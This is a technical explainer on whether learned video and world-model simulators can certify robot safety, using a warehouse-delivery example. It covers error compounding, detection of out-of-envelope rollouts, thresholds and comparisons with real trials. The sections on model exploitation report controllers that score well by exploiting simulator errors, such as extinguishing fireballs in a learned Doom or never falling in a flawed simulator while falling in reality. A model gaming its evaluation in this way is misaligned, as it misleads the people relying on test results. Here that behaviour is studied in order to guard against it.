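In theory, training a model by maximum likelihood offers a way around this, because it reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, $\delta\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. *AAD-1* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that if the expected KL divergence per step on the model's own rollouts is at most $\varepsilon$, the divergence over $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. Under these two bounds, guaranteeing a gap under 0.5 points over 100 frames would require an $\varepsilon$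 below 0.0000005. $\varepsilon$ is also hard to measure, because the training loss includes the unpredictability of the world. A loss that stops falling may mean that the model is poor or that people in aisles are hard to predict. Diffusion models, the usual choice for video, don't provide the likelihoods.

Engineers can easily measure pixel error, but Jiang shows that a small pixel error does not imply a small $\delta$. If every generated frame is very slightly too bright, it never matches the real one exactly, and $\delta$ is 1. Deleting a distant person also adds little pixel error, because it changes only a few pixels. Jiang suggests that this mismatch explains why learned models have a worse reputation for compounding error than the theory would predict. The theory's prediction depends on a small $\delta$, but training usually minimises something else.

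Even if the engineer could tell at a glance whether a generated frame was wrong in a way that mattered, measuring how often this happens would be impractical. Showing with 95% confidence that it happens in fewer than one step in 20,000 would take about 60,000 independent real steps without an error. Collecting that many steps would take about 600 deliveries, while 299 deliveries without a collision would be enough to show the company's claim directly.

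The bounds are also loose because they are computed as if every error changed the verdict. A simulator may get the pattern on a cardboard box wrong in every frame and still predict every collision correctly. For these reasons, the bounds can't be used to certify a camera-based simulator. Engineers can still use them to identify the features of a test that make errors dangerous, which are the number of steps and the error in the states that the tested system actually reaches.

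### Predictions that are close but never exact

A shelf that is one millimetre out of place should count as a small error, but $\delta$ and the KL divergence can make it look as large as possible. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a world that randomly adds or subtracts a number $c_1$ at each step, and a model that adds or subtracts a slightly different number $c_2$. Starting from a single known position, the two never land on the same spot, so $\delta$ is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite however close the numbers are. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, is $|c_1-c_2|$, so it is small when the numbers are close.

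With distances, the effect of an error depends on what later steps do to it. A process has a Lipschitz constant $K$ if one step never makes two states more than $K$ times as far apart as they were. If each prediction is off by at most $\Delta$, the distance $e_n$ after $n$ steps satisfies

$$e_n\le K e_{n-1}+\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_n\le\Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}).$$

Each step multiplies the existing error by a factor $K$ and adds a new error. Asadi and colleagues prove that $K$ can be the smaller of the constants for the real world and the model. If the simulator is off by one centimetre per step, the error after 50 steps can be up to about 11.6 metres when $K$ is 1.1, 0.5 metres when $K$ is 1, and about 0.1 metres when $K$ is 0.9.

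*DCARL* and *TriTD*, two 2026 papers on video generation, apply the same reasoning to generated frames. *DCARL* distinguishes persistent bias from random errors, which also accumulate even if they average zero. With a factor of 1, a bias of one centimetre per step adds up to a metre over 100 steps, whereas independent random errors of that size typically add up to about 10 centimetres. *TriTD* sums the errors over all the chunks of a video and finds that early errors contribute more to the total because they affect every later chunk. For 50 chunks and a factor of 1.1, its formula gives an error in the first chunk more than 1,000 times the weight of one in the last. With a factor of 0.9, the ratio is about 10.

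The theorem assumes a fixed sequence of actions. In closed loop, the control program's reactions also affect whether errors grow. A program that steers back to the middle of the aisle shrinks errors in sideways position. But if a program brakes only when a person is closer than two metres, a one-centimetre error can determine whether the robot stops, and no modest $K$ can bound the resulting change. An error that small can also determine whether a run counts as a collision. A bound on the size of the errors therefore gives little information about the failure rate if many runs end near the boundary between a collision and a near miss. This problem matters most when failures are rare.

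### What drives the growth in practice

The first broad experiments on how prediction errors grow used small systems. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks on artificial systems whose stability they could set with one number. Disturbances die out when this number is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. The prediction error soon levelled off for stable systems but climbed quickly for systems close to instability. Unstable systems diverged too fast for the researchers to plot the error.

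Other factors mattered less. More random noise raised the error but didn't make it grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 didn't make it grow faster either, as long as the dynamics stayed similar. The type of network and the details of training had smaller effects, and the best type for one simulated robot was often not the best for another. These results fit the Lipschitz analysis, in which the factor $K$ raises the error more than a somewhat larger $\Delta$ does.

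Lambert and colleagues also found that the error often levels off, but usually after the predictions have become useless for control, so a flat error curve doesn't show that a model is accurate. On the artificial systems, always predicting zero worked about as well as the neural networks. *SmallWorlds* (2025) raises a similar concern in a comparison of four world models. The error of one, MoSim, was relatively low over short runs but grew exponentially with length. The other three models' errors changed less. The paper suggests this may be because their predictions gradually lose information about the particular run and come to reflect the general dynamics they learned. In a safety test, such a model could simulate a plausible delivery that no longer has anything to do with the aisle in the starting frame.

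Errors are easier to see in video models. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, studied a robot simulator that generates five frames at a time for three cameras, then adds them to its input. Within seconds, a bowl dissolved into a shapeless blob and the robot arm drifted away from its commanded path. They attribute this to training the model only on real past frames, so that it never learns to handle the imperfect frames it generates in use. *LongForcing* (2026) reports oversaturated colours and fine-grained artefacts late in long videos, and links the drift to how much of a self-generated run the training covered.

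A video model that generates good short clips won't necessarily generate good long ones. *GigaWorld-1* scored rollouts over 40 seconds, one chunk at a time. Several general video models began plausibly, but later the viewpoint shifted and objects lost their identity, which a one-step test would have missed.

But a long rollout isn't the right test for every predictive model. In *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, Raghavan and Singh (2026) compared six state estimators, programs that work out a robot's position, under 24 sensing conditions. Errors in a replay with regular measurements predicted closed-loop tracking better than errors in 20-step rollouts without measurements. They advise testing a model with the same pattern of corrections it will have in use. A real robot keeps receiving measurements, but a simulated delivery receives none after its first frame, so by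 the same principle the warehouse engineer should test the simulator over 100 uncorrected steps.

### Shorter runs and training on the model's own output

The simplest remedy is to shorten the runs. Janner and colleagues replaced a few long rollouts with many short ones that branch off from recorded real states. The warehouse engineer could start each run 20 steps before the robot meets a person. At $\delta=0.001$, this reduces the possible gap from 9.5 to 2 percentage points. The short runs give a failure rate per encounter, so the company also needs to know how often encounters happen. The starting states also come from the old control program, so if the new one approaches the corner faster, the short runs begin at the wrong speed.

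Developers can also train the simulator on its own output. Bardhan and colleagues had their model generate up to nine clips in a row, then produce 16 continuations from that point. They scored each one by its visual similarity to the real recording and adjusted the model towards the better ones. The resulting model beat the original in about 98% of paired comparisons, and human raters preferred its rollouts 80% of the time.

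*RoboWorld* (2026) identifies a problem with training on self-generated frames. The recorded action was taken in the real state, but the model applies it to a generated state that has already drifted. Suppose the generated gripper is two centimetres to the left of the real one, so that it would miss the cup. The recording still shows the cup rising, so the model learns that closing the gripper in the wrong place lifts the cup. The scoring by Bardhan and colleagues seems to have the same problem. Better-looking rollouts could therefore also have optimism bias, the tendency to show success after actions that would fail in reality.

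Some network designs limit the drift. *GigaWorld-1* found that permanently keeping the first frame in memory improved its long rollouts throughout. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) normalises the network's internal signals, which caps how far a prediction can move per step, and uses 100 models, where earlier work often used five. The cap makes the possible error grow linearly instead of explosively, but a prediction within the cap can still be wrong.

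Luo and colleagues describe another method, which trains the model until a second network can't distinguish its runs from real ones. The model-error term then grows linearly with the effective horizon, but the policy-divergence term still grows with the square of that horizon, and reaching the same numerical error takes more data. Their survey's claim that the compounding problem is solved is therefore too strong for safety testing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that several remedies help but none eliminates the problem.

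### Predicting many steps at once

A model might limit this error growth by not using its own predictions as inputs. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a separate function for each number of steps ahead. The function for step 30 takes the real starting state and all 30 actions, and predicts the resulting state directly. In their bound for a one-step model, an error at step $h$ of an $H$-step run counts $H-h$ times because it affects all the later steps, while with the multi-step model it counts once. On three standard control problems, with predictions up to eight steps ahead, the multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model.

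Training $H$ functions takes $H$ times as much computation, and each is harder to learn. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed this trade-off for linear systems in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*. When the model's input includes the complete state, rolling out a one-step model gives the smallest error if there is a lot of data. When part of the state is hidden but the model is built as if it were all visible, direct multi-step prediction can be much more accurate. A warehouse camera doesn't show what is behind a shelf, which favours the multi-step approach. However, a video model with a long memory of past frames can recover some of what is hidden.

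Not feeding predicted states back into the model also helps with text. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that models without this feedback were more accurate over long runs than otherwise matched models with it. When the researchers planted a false fact in the state, it persisted in step-by-step rollouts, but its effect faded in the models without feedback.

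Closed-loop testing brings part of the problem back, because the control program needs a frame at every step to choose its next action. If the function for step 40 leaves out a person, the program doesn't brake at step 41, and all later functions receive a sequence of actions that would not have occurred in reality. The model also has to make predictions from whole sequences of actions, and the recordings may not include the sequence the new program produces. Even with only two possible commands per step, there are more than a million sequences of 20 commands.

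### Training for the errors that matter

Value-aware training addresses the other weakness of $\delta$, that it counts harmless errors. Let $V(s)$ be the chance of a later collision from state $s$. The error in one step that affects the failure rate is

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s')-P(s')\big)V(s')\Big|,$$

where $\hat P$ and $P$ are the simulated and real probabilities of the next state $s'$. If the simulator shifts 1% of the probability from one floor texture to another, and both lead to the same chance of collision, the error is zero. If it shifts 1% from "a person steps out", with a collision chance of 20%, to "nobody steps out", with 0.1%, the error is about 0.2 percentage points.

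But $V$ depends on the control program, and the company is running the evaluation because it doesn't know the program's chance of collision. The value-aware loss that Jiang describes therefore takes the worst case over a set of candidates for $V$. If the set contains every function between 0 and 1, the loss is $\delta$ again. If the set is narrow, the simulator may omit a detail that only the next control program reacts to.

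A popular shortcut is to train the model to predict only the rewards that follow a recorded sequence of actions, as in MuZero, a game-playing system. Jiang shows that a wrong model can score better than the true one under this training. Suppose a person steps out in front of a warehouse robot from the left or the right with equal probability, and the robot avoids a collision only by steering the other way. A wrong model always shows a blurred figure in the middle and gives a 50% chance of collision whatever the robot does. On recordings of robots that steered at random, the true model has an average squared error of 1/2, because it puts the person on the wrong side half the time. The blurred model's error is only 1/4. A control program that checks where the person is before steering never collides in reality, but it collides in half of the blurred model's runs.

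The danger also exists in deterministic worlds. Jiang constructs a model that matches reality for every sequence of actions except one. If the action is "right" at every step, the model predicts a reward of 100, but the real reward is zero. When the recorded actions are chosen at random, only about one in a million 20-step recordings will reveal the error, but a control program that always chooses "right" will encounter it on every run.

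## Testing how the simulator responds to actions and where it stops being valid

Recorded deliveries rarely contain the one sequence of actions that exposes an error like the one Jiang constructed, so evaluators have to search for such errors deliberately. Oefinger and colleagues arrange the necessary tests in an "admissibility ladder" with five levels. A simulator reaches a level only if it also meets the requirements of all the levels below.

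| Level | What the evaluator has to show | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays stable over time | No verdicts |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different rollouts | No verdicts, only the claim that the simulator responds to the tested system |
| L2: envelope-declared | Reactions match reality under declared conditions and up to a declared run length, and the simulator detects and refuses anything outside | Verdicts within the declared limits |
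| L3: failure-attributable | A protocol separates the simulator's failures from the tested system's | The same verdicts, with failures at and beyond the limits now detectable |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Simulated and real outcomes correlate within the limits | Use of the verdict as safety evidence |

The ladder is presented as an initial proposal, derived from first principles and by analogy with conventional simulation. Nobody has yet shown that its levels are sufficient, distinct or in the right order. The lowest level, L0, makes no sense for a latent-state simulator that produces no pictures, though the ladder is meant for video generators. The highest, L4, requires a correlation but does not specify how strong it must be, and even a perfect correlation would not support the warehouse company's claim about an absolute rate.

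### Two driving models on the lower levels

Oefinger and colleagues applied L0, L1 and part of L2 to Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), two driving models that generate video for a commanded path. They used 400 clips from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping.

The usual score for L0 is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A video-recognition network turns every clip into a list of numbers, and the FVD compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) clips:

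$$\mathrm{FVD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

Vista had the better FVD, 151.3 against 159.4, where lower is better. The gap was wider, 51.6 against 86.1, on a variant that is more sensitive to faults in motion. But FVD is calculated without the actions, so shuffling the commands among the generated clips would not change it, even if "stop" were paired with a video of a left turn.

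To test L1, the researchers used a network from *ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) to infer the car's manoeuvre and path from each generated video. The inferred manoeuvre matched the command in 33% of Vista's rollouts and 54% of Epona's, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. The average distance between the commanded and inferred positions was 4.56 metres for Vista and 2.35 metres for Epona. Only 8% of Vista's rollouts and 28% of Epona's ended within 3 metres of the commanded end point.

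Both models pass L1 because it only requires a match rate significantly above chance, which is a low standard for a safety test. Epona performed a different manoeuvre from the one commanded in nearly half the clips, and both models were poor at starting and stopping, the manoeuvres the warehouse company cares about most.

For L2, the researchers cut each rollout to its first $h$ seconds and looked for the largest $h$ at which the average position error stayed within 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane. The result was 1.6 seconds for Vista and 3.2 for Epona. These figures overstate how long the models stay within 1.8 metres, because the error is averaged over the whole period up to $h$. If the error grows steadily from zero, an average of 1.8 metres means about 3.6 metres at the end. The researchers also compared the path with the command rather than with a real car's motion, and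 they did not test whether either model could reject unfamiliar inputs. So neither model has reached L2.

They checked the measuring network before using it. On real clips, its average error in locating the car was 0.77 metres, and its manoeuvre labels agreed with a rule-based classification 93.4% of the time, close to the 94.03% that Arai and colleagues had reported. They also scored Vista's published rollouts and reproduced its published match rate of 30.7%. These are good checks of the procedure, but they don't show how accurate the network is on generated video, where it might make different mistakes. The average error of 0.77 metres is also large compared with a limit of 1.8 metres.

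The two models differ in design, training data and size, so the trial can't establish why Epona follows commands better. But it does show that someone who chooses a simulator by picture quality may choose the one that responds worse to actions.

### Actions that the recordings lack

Oefinger and colleagues describe the problem of unfamiliar actions as one of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one controller would perform from data that another controller collected. A standard method gives each recorded run the weight

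$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ is a controller's probability of choosing action $a_t$ after history $h_t$. Runs that the new controller would produce more often count for more. If the old controller never braked late, there is no late-braking run to reweight, and the statistician can see that the data do not answer the question. A learned simulator has the same gap in its data (the action-coverage gap), but it generates a plausible video anyway.

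The easiest test of whether a simulator responds to actions uses only existing recordings. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) randomly swap the actions among clips and measure how much the error of the next prediction rises. If it rises by less than 10%, they conclude that the model ignores actions. Their model, trained on 200 simulated control tasks, had an error 1.59 times as large with shuffled actions on ten familiar tasks, but only 1.12 times as large on ten new ones. The warehouse engineer should run this test separately on scenes with people in them, since a model could respond well to steering in empty aisles and still ignore braking near people.

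A stricter test runs the same unfamiliar actions in the learned simulator and in a trusted environment, then compares the results. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to six models of robot arms, using 1,750 action sequences in 50 tasks. Some sequences came from expert demonstrations. The others were expert actions with small changes, expert actions applied to a different starting state, actions chosen by learned controllers, and actions sampled from everything the arms could feasibly do. The researchers ran every sequence in a conventional simulator for reference. They used a network to estimate the grippers' positions from the videos, with an average error of 3.28 millimetres on the reference videos.

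When trained only on expert demonstrations, all six models did worse on other actions. Their error score, which combines position and rotation errors with a penalty for broken images, rose by 0.022 to 0.048 metres. Some videos were visibly broken, while others showed smooth, believable motion that didn't match the command. Training on a wider range of actions helped, cutting the overall error of one model, Motus, from 0.071 to 0.037.

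The extra data can come from poor controllers. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained pairs of models on the same 200 demonstrations, then added 1,000 runs by an early version of a controller to one model's training data and 1,000 runs by the final version to the other's. The early version's actions were more varied, and its runs included failures. The models trained on those runs predicted held-out runs better at every horizon on both tasks. The warehouse company therefore has a reason to keep recordings of control programs it has abandoned.

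### Why tuning a system in the simulator finds its errors

Developers often use the same simulator to improve a control program and then to test it. To improve it, they try many variants and keep those with the best simulated results. A variant can get a good result because it is safe or because it reaches situations in which the simulator wrongly shows a safe outcome. Suppose that 1,000 variants all have a real collision rate of 1%, and that the simulator's errors for them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The variant with the best simulated result will appear to have a collision rate of about 0.35%. Running more rollouts doesn't help, because the developers have selected the variant with the most favourable simulator error.

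This problem, called model exploitation, dates back to the first modern world models. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a learned version of the video game Doom. The controller got a high score by extinguishing the monsters' fireballs, which is impossible in the real game.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured a more recent case. Singh rebuilt a published simulator of a four-legged robot from 200 seconds of recorded walking and trained controllers inside it. At most 0.2% of their simulated runs ended in a fall. In a conventional physics simulator, the same controllers fell in all 80 runs. The recordings contained no falls, so the network had no examples from which to learn what leads to one. The failed controllers also reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those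 of the original developers' controller. (Singh built the physics simulator by hand and used no real robot.)

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where one controller ranks strictly above another in the simulator but below it in reality. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible controllers is large. It also derives a run length within which developers can avoid exploitation under a weaker definition.

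Developers can reduce the damage from simulator errors. On a set of simulated robot tasks, *HaWMPO* (2026) accounted for hallucinated rollouts during training and reached an average success rate of 63.7%, 6.9 points above a method that trained in a world model without this correction. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats simulator training as a game against an opponent that looks for the controller with the largest gap between simulated and real performance. An evaluator can also search for controllers whose simulated results look suspiciously good and run them in reference trials. At a minimum, the company should not judge the program by results from the simulator in which it tuned the program. A second simulator is better only if its errors are different, which is unlikely if it learned from the same recordings.

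### Detecting when a rollout leaves the envelope

L2 requires the simulator to reject runs outside its validity envelope. To do this, it needs a number that rises when its predictions become unreliable, and a threshold above which it rejects the run.

The most common number is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task. The idea is that the data force the networks to agree where there are plenty of examples and leave them free to differ elsewhere. But they also differ about things that are simply unpredictable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, subtract this part in their method, UNISafe. If $K$ networks predict the distributions $f_1,\dots,f_K$ for the next state, their measure is

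$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H(f_k),$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If every network gives a person the same 50% chance of stepping out, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If half of them are sure that the person will step out and the other half are sure of the opposite, $u$ is large.

Seo and colleagues use $u$ to stop a robot before it acts in an unfamiliar way, treating every state where $u$ exceeds the threshold as a failure. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a safety filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with their filter, UNISafe. The share of runs that the arm didn't finish rose from 1% to 8%. This is indirect evidence for refusing rollouts, because the test measured prevented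 accidents rather than detected prediction errors.

Singh compared the networks' disagreement with their prediction errors, using the original developers' version of the legged-robot simulator. Disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but it greatly understated their size. If the spread among the networks were an accurate standard deviation, 68% of outcomes would lie within one standard deviation, but only 4.6% did. The spread was too small by a factor of 6.6 after one step and 31 after 100, so a threshold chosen from single steps would be far too lax for whole runs. This is partly because the five networks share 89% of their parameters and each step starts from their averaged prediction. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the share of outcomes within one standard deviation to 33%. Even fully separate networks can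 agree on a wrong prediction about forklifts if they all learned from recordings without any.

Density scores, which don't need an ensemble, measure how common a state is in the training data or how far it is from the nearest training examples, on the assumption that the model predicts familiar-looking states correctly. This assumption fails if the score is based only on the predicted state. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that drives into a forbidden region missing from the training data. In the next frame, the model moves the car to a safe place that is well covered by the training data. The score misses the error because the new state is ordinary, even though the jump to it was not. In a related test, a safety monitor based on the density of states alone recognised 56% of the unsafe states. Including the action raised this to 87%, and UNISafe's disagreement measure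 reached 95%.

Hansen and Wang use three signals from the video model itself to detect bad rollouts: how much a predicted latent state changes when it is converted into a picture and back, how much a prediction still changes during the last stages of its generation, and how much predictions from different random seeds differ. When divided by the amount of motion in the scene, all three signals had a rank correlation with rollout quality of about 0.80 in absolute value. They also distinguished bad rollouts from good ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 0.5. Distance to the nearest training examples had an AUROC of only 0.81 for detecting ignored actions and 0.73 for detecting rollouts worse than a frozen picture.

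These results are less impressive than they look. The amount of motion alone scored 0.93 at detecting rollouts worse than a frozen picture, slightly better than the picture-and-back signal. Predictions from different random seeds also differ when the world itself is unpredictable, so a detector based on those differences might reject many scenes just because they contain people. Hansen and Wang tested only simulated tasks and a fairly small model. Singh's alarms for use during a run did worse. One that checked whether joint angles follow from joint speeds scored 0.54, and another scored 0.50 where counting the steps scored 0.64. Evaluators should compare any detector with trivial ones, such as motion or step count, before relying on it.

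### Choosing the threshold

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from data without assuming a particular distribution. The company takes $N$ recorded deliveries kept out of training, computes one score for each, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$. With 199 deliveries and $\alpha=5\%$, the threshold is the 190th smallest score. A new delivery of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold.

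The guarantee holds only for deliveries "of the same kind". It limits how often the detector refuses familiar deliveries, but not how many unfamiliar ones it lets through. A new control program produces deliveries of a different kind, so even the false-alarm rate is no longer guaranteed. The threshold still matters a great deal in practice. When Seo and colleagues raised theirs by 0.3, the share of unsafe states that the monitor recognised fell from 95% to 43%. When they lowered it by 0.3, the share of safe states recognised fell from 93% to 85%.

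When scoring a whole run, Seo and colleagues ignore a small fraction of the highest values, which makes the threshold less sensitive to noise. This is risky for a collision test, because a simulator that goes wrong for only 3 of 100 steps may do so just as the robot reaches the person. The company should use the highest value in the run and accept a higher threshold.

To measure how much the detector misses, the company needs runs it knows are outside the envelope. For example, it could train a copy of the simulator without forklift recordings and count how many forklift scenes the detector flags.

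### What to do with refused rollouts

A refused rollout has an unknown outcome unless the judge detected a collision before the alarm, in which case the run counts as a failure. Neither a collision nor a safe arrival after the alarm should count, because both come from predictions that the detector has rejected.

Dropping these runs would be a mistake. Suppose the detector refuses 3% of the warehouse company's 10,000 runs, and the other 9,700 contain 50 failures. Without the refused runs, the failure rate is $50/9{,}700$, or 0.52%, which looks like a pass. But the refused runs are probably the ones in which the new program did something the old robots never did. If all 300 would have been safe, the rate is 0.5%, and if all would have failed, it is

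$$\frac{50+300}{10{,}000}=3.5\%.$$

Adding the sampling error widens the range to 0.4–3.9%. The claim of less than 1% has no support yet, even if the simulator and judge were right about all the other runs.

The bounds also show how to rescue the claim. For the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval to stay below 1%, there can be at most 80 failures in total, and so at most 30 among the refused runs, or 10% of them. The company can draw refused runs at random and stage their starting scenes with real robots and dummies. If 29 such trials pass without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among refused runs is 9.8%, which is just enough. (The combined confidence is somewhat below 95%.)

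If the company set $\alpha$ to 3%, it should expect about 3% refusals even from deliveries like the recorded ones. A refusal rate of 12% would mean that the new program often leaves the envelope.

Evaluators comparing simulators need a similar rule so that a model can't rank higher because some of its rollouts are too broken to measure. Chen and colleagues give each visually broken rollout a fixed penalty. Among the six models trained on expert demonstrations, Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the lowest raw path error, but 13% of its videos failed the visual check. With the penalty, it fell to third.

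### Attributing a failure to the simulator or the tested system

For L3, Oefinger and colleagues want a protocol based on real failure data that separates the two kinds of failure, but they admit that such data are scarce and specific to each field. A partial substitute is to run a controller whose real behaviour is already known, because if a reliable controller fails in the simulator, the simulator is at fault.

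Singh did this with the original developers' walking controller, which fell in only 1 of 80 runs in the physics simulator. One newly trained simulator predicted the physics simulator's behavior more accurately than the developers' simulator did at 1, 8 and 100 steps, yet the controller fell in 39% of runs in the new simulator and never fell in the developers'. In a secondary analysis, the test was also better than short-range prediction error at ranking 19 simulators by how well controllers trained in them later walked.

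The warehouse company can run its old control program through the simulator in the same way and compare the collision rate with its incident log. This comparison detects false alarms more easily than missed collisions, since the old program rarely causes collisions. It also provides little evidence about how the simulator handles actions that only the new program takes.

### Waabi's 99.7% realism score

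Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, has published a single number for the accuracy of its simulator. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes the method. Waabi recreates a recorded drive in its neural simulator, Waabi World, lets the same driving software drive there in closed loop, and compares the two paths of the truck. The realism score is

$$(1-\text{average relative distance})\times100,$$

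and Waabi World got 99.7%. According to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi ran many thousands of snippets of about 20 seconds each. Urtasun, the company's founder, explained the score as an error of up to 10 centimetres when a truck advances 30 metres.

This is a much better test than the FVD because it compares the tested system's closed-loop behaviour with real driving. Urtasun also makes a good argument for comparing matched pairs of runs instead of overall statistics. A simulator could produce the right number of hard stops even if the software brakes for imaginary pedestrians in simulation and for shreds of tyre on the road in reality.

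Waabi calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator is faithful, which goes too far. At 30 metres per second, a truck covers 600 metres in a 20-second snippet. If the score divides the error by the distance travelled, as Urtasun's explanation suggests, an error of 0.3% would be 1.8 metres by the end. If a real truck hit a stalled car after 400 metres and the simulated truck stopped two metres short of it, the simulator would have missed the collision, but the snippet would still score about 99.5% or higher. Three of the five example scenarios that Waabi published scored lower than that.

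An average can also hide a few large errors. If the simulated truck ended up far off, at a relative distance of 10%, in 3% of snippets and matched the real truck perfectly in the rest, the score would still be 99.7%. Waabi's announcement gives neither the spread of the scores nor a separate score for emergencies. All five published examples are orderly motorway manoeuvres such as changing lanes or taking an exit. The score also applies only to the software release that drove both trucks, and a later release that brakes differently might take the simulator outside the range where it is valid. Finally, a matched pair needs a real drive, which doesn't exist for the rare accidents that are the main reason for simulating.

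Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Wayve, told TTNews that the match was strong but that "without technical details, its significance is unclear". Waabi still advertises the figure. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) found no similar measurements from other companies, and Waymo referred only to internal benchmarks. To support a safety case, Waabi would also have to report how often the simulated and real trucks had the same outcome, especially in near misses. *GigaWorld-1* applies this stricter test to robot arms, on the grounds that a simulator can reproduce recordings accurately and still fail to penalise bad actions.

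## What comparisons with reference trials show about simulated failures

Waabi's score measures how closely a simulated truck follows the path of a real one, but a safety verdict depends on how a run ends. A more direct test is to run several controllers in both a learned simulator and a reference environment and compare each controller's success rate in the two.

Some of the strongest evidence in favour of learned simulators comes from a real two-armed robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind compared eight versions of one controller on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. The team made the simulator by training the video generator Veo 2 further on robot recordings, and it generated all four of the robot's camera views. The team tested the controllers on the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction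 on the robot and in the simulator. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. Its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the first camera frame, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the best version of the controller, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, the cloth more, and handling an unfamiliar object most. The rollouts also suggested why unfamiliar objects caused trouble. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the controller reached for a familiar banana instead. Versions of the controller were harder to compare on unfamiliar objects because all of them rarely succeeded.

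This comparison used more than 1,600 real trials, so it is good evidence that a learned simulator can rank controllers. It is weaker evidence that a simulator can rank controllers that behave very differently from one another, since all eight were variants of a single design.

### Correlation, rank violation and absolute gap

Researchers usually summarise such comparisons with Pearson's correlation. If $x_i$ is the real success or failure rate of controller $i$ and $y_i$ is the simulated one, it is

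$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages. It equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, however steep or shallow the line is and however far it lies from perfect agreement. Suppose three warehouse control programs have real collision rates of 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.6%, and the simulator misses half of all collisions. The simulated rates are 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%, so the correlation is a perfect 1, yet the third program appears to meet the 1% limit.

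The correlation also depends on how much the controllers differ. If the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the controllers' real rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, $r$ will be about 0.99. If the controllers are similar and their real rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, $r$ will be about 0.32 with the same simulator. A company choosing between two late versions of a program is in the second situation.

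The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures only whether the order is right:

$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\;|x_i-x_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(y_i<y_j)\neq(x_i<x_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator ranks controllers $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each controller, the formula takes the largest real difference between it and any controller it is wrongly ordered with, then averages these values over all controllers. Swapping two nearly equal controllers therefore adds little to the MMRV. In DeepMind's comparison of altered scenes for the best controller, the MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86.

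An MMRV of 0.06 is low when success rates vary widely, but the measure is almost useless for rare failures. If a simulator ranked the three warehouse programs in reverse order, the MMRV would be only about 0.011, because their real rates differ by at most 1.2 percentage points.

The mean absolute gap is the average of $|x_i-y_i|$. It detects the bias that the other two measures miss, and in the warehouse example it is 0.47 points. But it can be small even when the simulated collisions occur in the wrong deliveries. If a program really collides in 1% of deliveries, and the simulator reproduces none of those collisions but produces collisions in about 1% of the safe deliveries, the two rates agree even though every simulated collision is false.

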